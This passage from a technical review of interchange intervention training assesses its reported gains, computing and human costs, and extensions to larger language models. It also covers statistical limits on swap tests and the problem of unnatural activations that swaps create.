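| Explanations, CLIP+MFB on e-SNLI-VE | 41.3 | 76.2 | rose | Classifier's outputs after swaps, and its weights |
| Explanations, FLAVA on memes | 45.2 | 25.1 | fell | The same |
| Glucose error at 30 minutes (mg/dL) | 17.4 | 16.0 | rose (smaller error) | Simulator's answers after swaps |

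The 90% entailment score comes from an earlier BERT. The star-rating rows compare a proxy with the classifier it copies, and the explanation rows add weight matching to the swaps, so none of these rows isolates the effect of the intervention loss.

The large gains in score came where the ordinary training data lacked information that the causal model supplied. In the digit task, adding that information through image augmentation worked nearly as well. Where the ordinary training data was already sufficient, the interchange intervention loss usually changed the score by a point or two.

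IIT reduced the average error in the glucose study only slightly. In the conference version, Esponera and Cinà report "significant reductions in RMSE (approximately 16 and 23 mg/dL, respectively)" at 30 and 45 minutes, but those numbers match the errors that remained after IIT. The errors also varied less between training runs with IIT, which may matter more in practice than the small drop in the average.

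### The computing cost of an update

Call the cost of running the network forward once F. By a common estimate, computing the gradients costs about twice as much, so an ordinary update costs 3F. Let d be the depth of the aligned neurons as a fraction of the network, from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. The source run only has to reach the aligned neurons and come back, which costs 3dF. The base run, with the copied state, goes all the way through for another 3F:

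$$3F+3dF=3F\,(1+d)$$

One intervention therefore takes as much computation as 1 + d ordinary updates. That is barely more than one update in the digit task, where the alignment is near the bottom of the network, and about 1.5 updates for BERT with the alignment halfway up.

The task loss adds one more update, for a total of 2 + d. A programmer can save some of this computation, because the base run below the aligned neurons is the same whether or not anything is copied above it. If that part is shared, two runs pass through the lower layers (source and base) and two through the upper layers (altered and unaltered), so the total is two ordinary updates wherever the aligned neurons are. Strict IIT needs between three and five updates if each of its three losses gets a separate gradient step, as in the first InterpBench networks of Gupta and colleagues. Memory use also rises, because computing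 the gradients requires the activations of both runs.

The number of pairs can affect total compute more than the compute needed for each pair. In the entailment experiment, pairing each of 50,000 base examples with 20 sources made a million pairs. At the equivalent of 1.5 ordinary updates per pair, one pass through them takes as much compute as 30 ordinary passes over the base examples. Searching a frozen network for an alignment also takes time; the 2021 search through BERT took 154 experiments, or about 177 hours in all. IIT avoids such a search if the first alignment works, but trying six layers means training six networks.

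### The human cost

Someone also has to write the causal model, obtain the counterfactual labels and choose the alignment. For digits and navigation, the causal model is a few lines of code, and running it produces the labels. For restaurant reviews, people had to rewrite the texts.

The glucose experiment shows how much work it can take to prepare an algorithm for a real-world problem. Esponera and Cinà started from equations that others had spent years developing. They used the 2008 release of the simulator because the official versions of later releases had no academic licence. They had to simplify the equations and decide which of 64 patient parameters could reasonably be available to a device. The explainer that Bandyopadhyay and colleagues trained needs no hand-written algorithm, but it has to be retrained for every combination of classifier and dataset.

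*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that methods with an explicit causal model scale poorly with the complexity of the causal structure, not only with the size of the network. With k intermediate variables, for example, there are k single-variable losses but 2ᵏ − 1 sets of variables that could change together. That is 15 sets for the four digits and 8,191 for the 13 glucose variables, not counting the choice of source input for each variable.

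### Larger language models

No one seems to have used IIT, with a hand-written algorithm and copied activations, to train a language model with billions of weights. The explainer of Bandyopadhyay and colleagues has about 450 million trained weights, but its swaps take place only in small classifiers attached to the larger networks. Studies of larger models, such as *Arithmetic in the Wild*, mostly run interchange interventions with the model's weights frozen. Needing two or three times the usual computation per update would hardly stop anyone from trying IIT on a model of a few billion weights. It is harder to find an algorithm worth imposing and a place in the model to put it.

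Two methods from 2026 train larger models under interventions by avoiding most of that work. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models to report their own internal values, such as the activation of one neuron at a given word. They tested eight models, and their main results come from models with 1 to 2 billion weights. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports correlated well with the neuron's natural activations. But when they set the neuron to another value, the reports often did not match the new value, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to infer the activation from other signals that usually accompany it, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

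Their remedy sets the neuron to a random value v during training and uses v as the right answer:

$$\mathcal{L}=w\,\ell(\hat a,\,a)+(1-w)\,\ell(\hat a_{v},\,v)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Here a is the natural activation, â is the model's report of it, and â_v is the report after the neuron is set to v. The function ℓ measures the error, and the last term keeps the model's predictions of ordinary text close to the original model's. Training with this loss fixed most of the bypass without making reports of natural activations worse, and it helped most on text unlike the training data, such as Bengali. The skill carried over to new word positions but not to neurons or layers absent from training.

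Unlike IIT, the method needs no source run, because the neuron's activation is itself the thing to report.

The method in *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) needs only pairs of prompts that have the same form but different right answers. It cuts the least important connections in a model by making them carry activations from the other prompt. It then trains a small set of added weights until the model's output probabilities match the original model's again. Training on the right answers instead could let the model relearn the task through any remaining connections. The method keeps a cut only if accuracy and the prediction of ordinary text stay within set limits.

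On four tasks and eight models with up to 4 billion weights, the resulting circuits were smaller than the best ones found in frozen models in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. This takes less human effort than IIT, but the circuit comes without labels, so someone still has to work out what each remaining component does.

### Success and failure as evidence about learnability

IIT can also test whether a network can learn a given algorithm. If the network reaches a high IIA on new pairs, its architecture can carry the variable at the chosen site, and gradient descent can find suitable weights from that starting point when the labels require it. Ordinary training may still produce a different algorithm, as BERT's low IIA after data augmentation suggests. Tang and colleagues' models likewise learned a bypass until the training penalised it.

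To learn which algorithm a network acquires through ordinary training, a researcher has to train one without swaps and then examine it, for example with distributed alignment search (DAS). Imposing a rival algorithm at the same site would also help. If IIT can make a network compute (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) equally easily, success with the first is no evidence that the network tends to add that way. Senthil Kumar ran a similar check by repeating the search for small circuits without changing any weights. The circuits were larger than those found with training in 29 of 32 cases, so most of the reduction in size came from the training rather than from small circuits already present in the original model.

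A failure is harder to interpret, since the algorithm, the alignment, the optimiser or the data could be at fault. Each calls for a different control:

| Possible cause | Control | Result that would implicate it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Compare the causal model's answers with the task's labels; try a rival algorithm | The causal model contradicts the labels, or the rival succeeds at the same site |
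| Alignment | Move or widen the site and change nothing else | Training succeeds at the new site |
| Optimiser | Change the seed and settings; start from weights set by hand to run the algorithm | The hand-set weights keep a low loss, but training from other weights never reaches it |
| Data | Measure IIA on training pairs and new pairs; add more varied pairs | IIA is high on training pairs and low on new ones |

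Some earlier failures match a row of this table. BERT learned the entailment algorithm when the alignment was at layer 6 but did worse when it was in the first few layers, which suggests that the alignment was the problem. Training InterpBench-style networks on the sum of the three losses had failed until Anders and Garriga-Alonso changed one optimiser setting. The untyped digit network passed the swaps between training images but not those between test images, so the problem was its data.

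Geiger and colleagues did not run enough of these controls to explain the failure on southwest targets in the navigation task, so the failure doesn't show that the architecture can't combine "west" with "south".

The control with hand-set weights is especially useful because it tests whether the architecture can implement the algorithm, without relying on training to find the weights. For small transformers, the Tracr compiler can provide such weights. If a network with these weights passes every swap, any later failure with the same architecture has to come from the training.

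### What a sample of swaps can establish

Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 pairs of inputs at random, performs the swap on each, and finds no mismatch. The true failure rate f could still be above zero. If the draws are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − f)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-f)^{1000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.30\%$$

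For the addition task, with its million pairs, 0.3% leaves room for about 3,000 mismatches. The limit rises quickly when the test is a little less clean:

| Result of the test | Upper limit on the failure rate (95%) |
|---|---|
| No failures in 1,000 pairs | 0.30% |
| One failure in 1,000 pairs | 0.47% |
| No failures, counting only the 500 swaps that should change the answer | 0.60% |
| No failures at the best of 154 candidate sites | 0.80% |

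The limit in the third row applies only to swaps that should change the answer, because a network unaffected by swaps would get all the others right. The last row divides the permitted 5% error among 154 sites, the number of combinations of variable and layer that the 2021 search covered.

Test pairs that reuse the same inputs are not independent. For example, 32 inputs make 1,024 ordered pairs, but if one input in a hundred triggers a fault, there is a 72% chance that none of the 32 does, and the test would then come out perfect. The pairs also have to be new, because the network has been trained to get the training pairs right.

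The 0.3% limit assumes that the researcher fixed the number of pairs in advance. Asiaee gives limits that stay valid even if she checks the results after every swap and stops when she likes. The simplest version is wide, about 9.5 percentage points either side of the estimate after 1,000 swaps. In a better version, an imaginary gambler bets against each possible failure rate, and the researcher rules out any rate against which the gambler multiplies his stake by 20. If a rate is the true one, he has at most a 5% chance of ever doing so.

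Asiaee tried both versions on a handwritten-digit classifier and a compressed copy that kept half of one layer's 512 neurons. The betting method needed 93 swaps to certify that the two networks agreed at least 90% of the time, while the simpler method needed 1,219.

These limits apply only to the distribution of inputs and swaps from which the sample was drawn. Asiaee estimated the agreement between the same two networks at 98.4% when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but at 55.9% when the chance was 50%. For IIT, a limit estimated from single-variable swaps doesn't apply to joint swaps, nor does one estimated from training-like inputs apply to a novel colour or direction. Asiaee adds that no amount of sampling can show whether the chosen algorithm captures the causal structure of interest.

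Khanzadeh and colleagues offer a certificate that holds for every intervention within a set limit, not just on average. They start with a list of candidate causal models that all fit the ordinary data. At each step, they perform a permitted intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree and discard those whose predictions were wrong. They stop when no permitted intervention can separate the remaining candidates. If the true model was on the list, these candidates must agree with it on every permitted intervention. For their digit classifiers, the procedure took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

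The procedure's weak point is its list of candidates. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the procedure could issue a false certificate without any warning. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of these false certificates, so random testing is a useful supplement, although passing all 20 on its own only limits the failure rate to about 14%.

### Activations that no input produces

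An interchange intervention combines parts of two runs, and the resulting state may be one that no input would produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that enough swaps will produce such a state unless the activations fill a box whose sides are parallel to the neurons' axes. Suppose, for example, that the activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1, and that one input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Taking the first neuron from the first run and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues also measured such departures for several common methods, including a version of DAS.

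IIT can sometimes produce a network in which swaps create only states that ordinary inputs also produce. This happens in an AND network if its two neurons hold exactly p and q, because every swap then gives the state for one of the four ordinary inputs. But the digit, navigation and entailment experiments rely partly on unnatural states. In the digit and navigation tasks, the swaps that helped most combined values that never occur together in training, and in the entailment task, the copied relation contradicts the words around it.

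A swap can produce activations that differ from those ordinary inputs produce. Grant and colleagues distinguish between harmless differences, which don't affect later layers, and pernicious ones, which turn on pathways that ordinary inputs never activate. With a pernicious difference, the swap can produce the expected answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on all ordinary test prompts, so the researchers could switch them off and see which swaps had depended on them. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", two standard measures of how far the altered activations lie from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying the successful swaps that relied on a planted pathway (AUROC 0.21 to 0.46).

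Looking further along in the network worked better. Liu and Chen forced each later neuron back into the range it has on ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This detected planted pathways well when individual neurons left their normal range (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00), but was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

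*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that altered activations in the model Gemma 3 stayed within the natural range. Liu and Chen's results suggest that this finding alone offers little reassurance. The Gemma study has a stronger argument, because interventions at the next word position moved the activations about as far but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence.

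Training under swaps may make the problem worse. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways visible in single neurons, and 81% to 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task ran mainly through those pathways. They found almost no such reliance in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. When they barred DAS from the directions that carry the real signal in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task depended on unusual activity.

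DAS can only use pathways that already exist, while IIT changes the weights and could build new ones. A network might therefore learn to answer ordinary inputs in its old way and use the imposed algorithm only when it detects a swap. The closest evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, whose method often works best when the inserted values are drawn from a range ten times as wide as the neuron's natural one. In their models, natural and inserted values passed through overlapping but distinct sets of attention heads, and some heads attended to the neuron's position mainly after an intervention.

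Nobody seems to have looked for this in a network trained with IIT. Liu and Chen's test would be a reasonable start. Grant and colleagues describe a loss that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. In a model with 7 billion weights, it did so without lowering the accuracy of DAS. This loss could be added to IIT, although it would work against swaps meant to create new combinations.

### Whether the structure survives further training

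There also seems to be no study of what happens to a network's imposed structure after further training without swaps. The task loss does little to preserve that structure. In the 3x + 2 network, the two unused components can grow back without raising the task loss, as long as they cancel each other out.

Studies of circuits that arose through ordinary training have had mixed results. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) followed Pythia-1.4B through fine-tuning on five mathematical tasks. The circuits found at each stage reproduced the model's behaviour well, with faithfulness above 80% in nearly every case, but their components and connections changed between stages. Because the researchers searched for a new circuit each time, we can't tell whether the original one would still have worked. Senthil Kumar cites other work in which a circuit kept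 its function even though the attention heads performing it changed.

For IIT, a move of this kind would count as a loss even if the network still implemented the algorithm, because the alignment specifies particular neurons. One could test for this with little effort by training the InterpBench networks further on their own tasks, without swaps, and measuring IIA at the original alignment. Where IIA had fallen, one could use DAS to check whether the variables had moved or disappeared.
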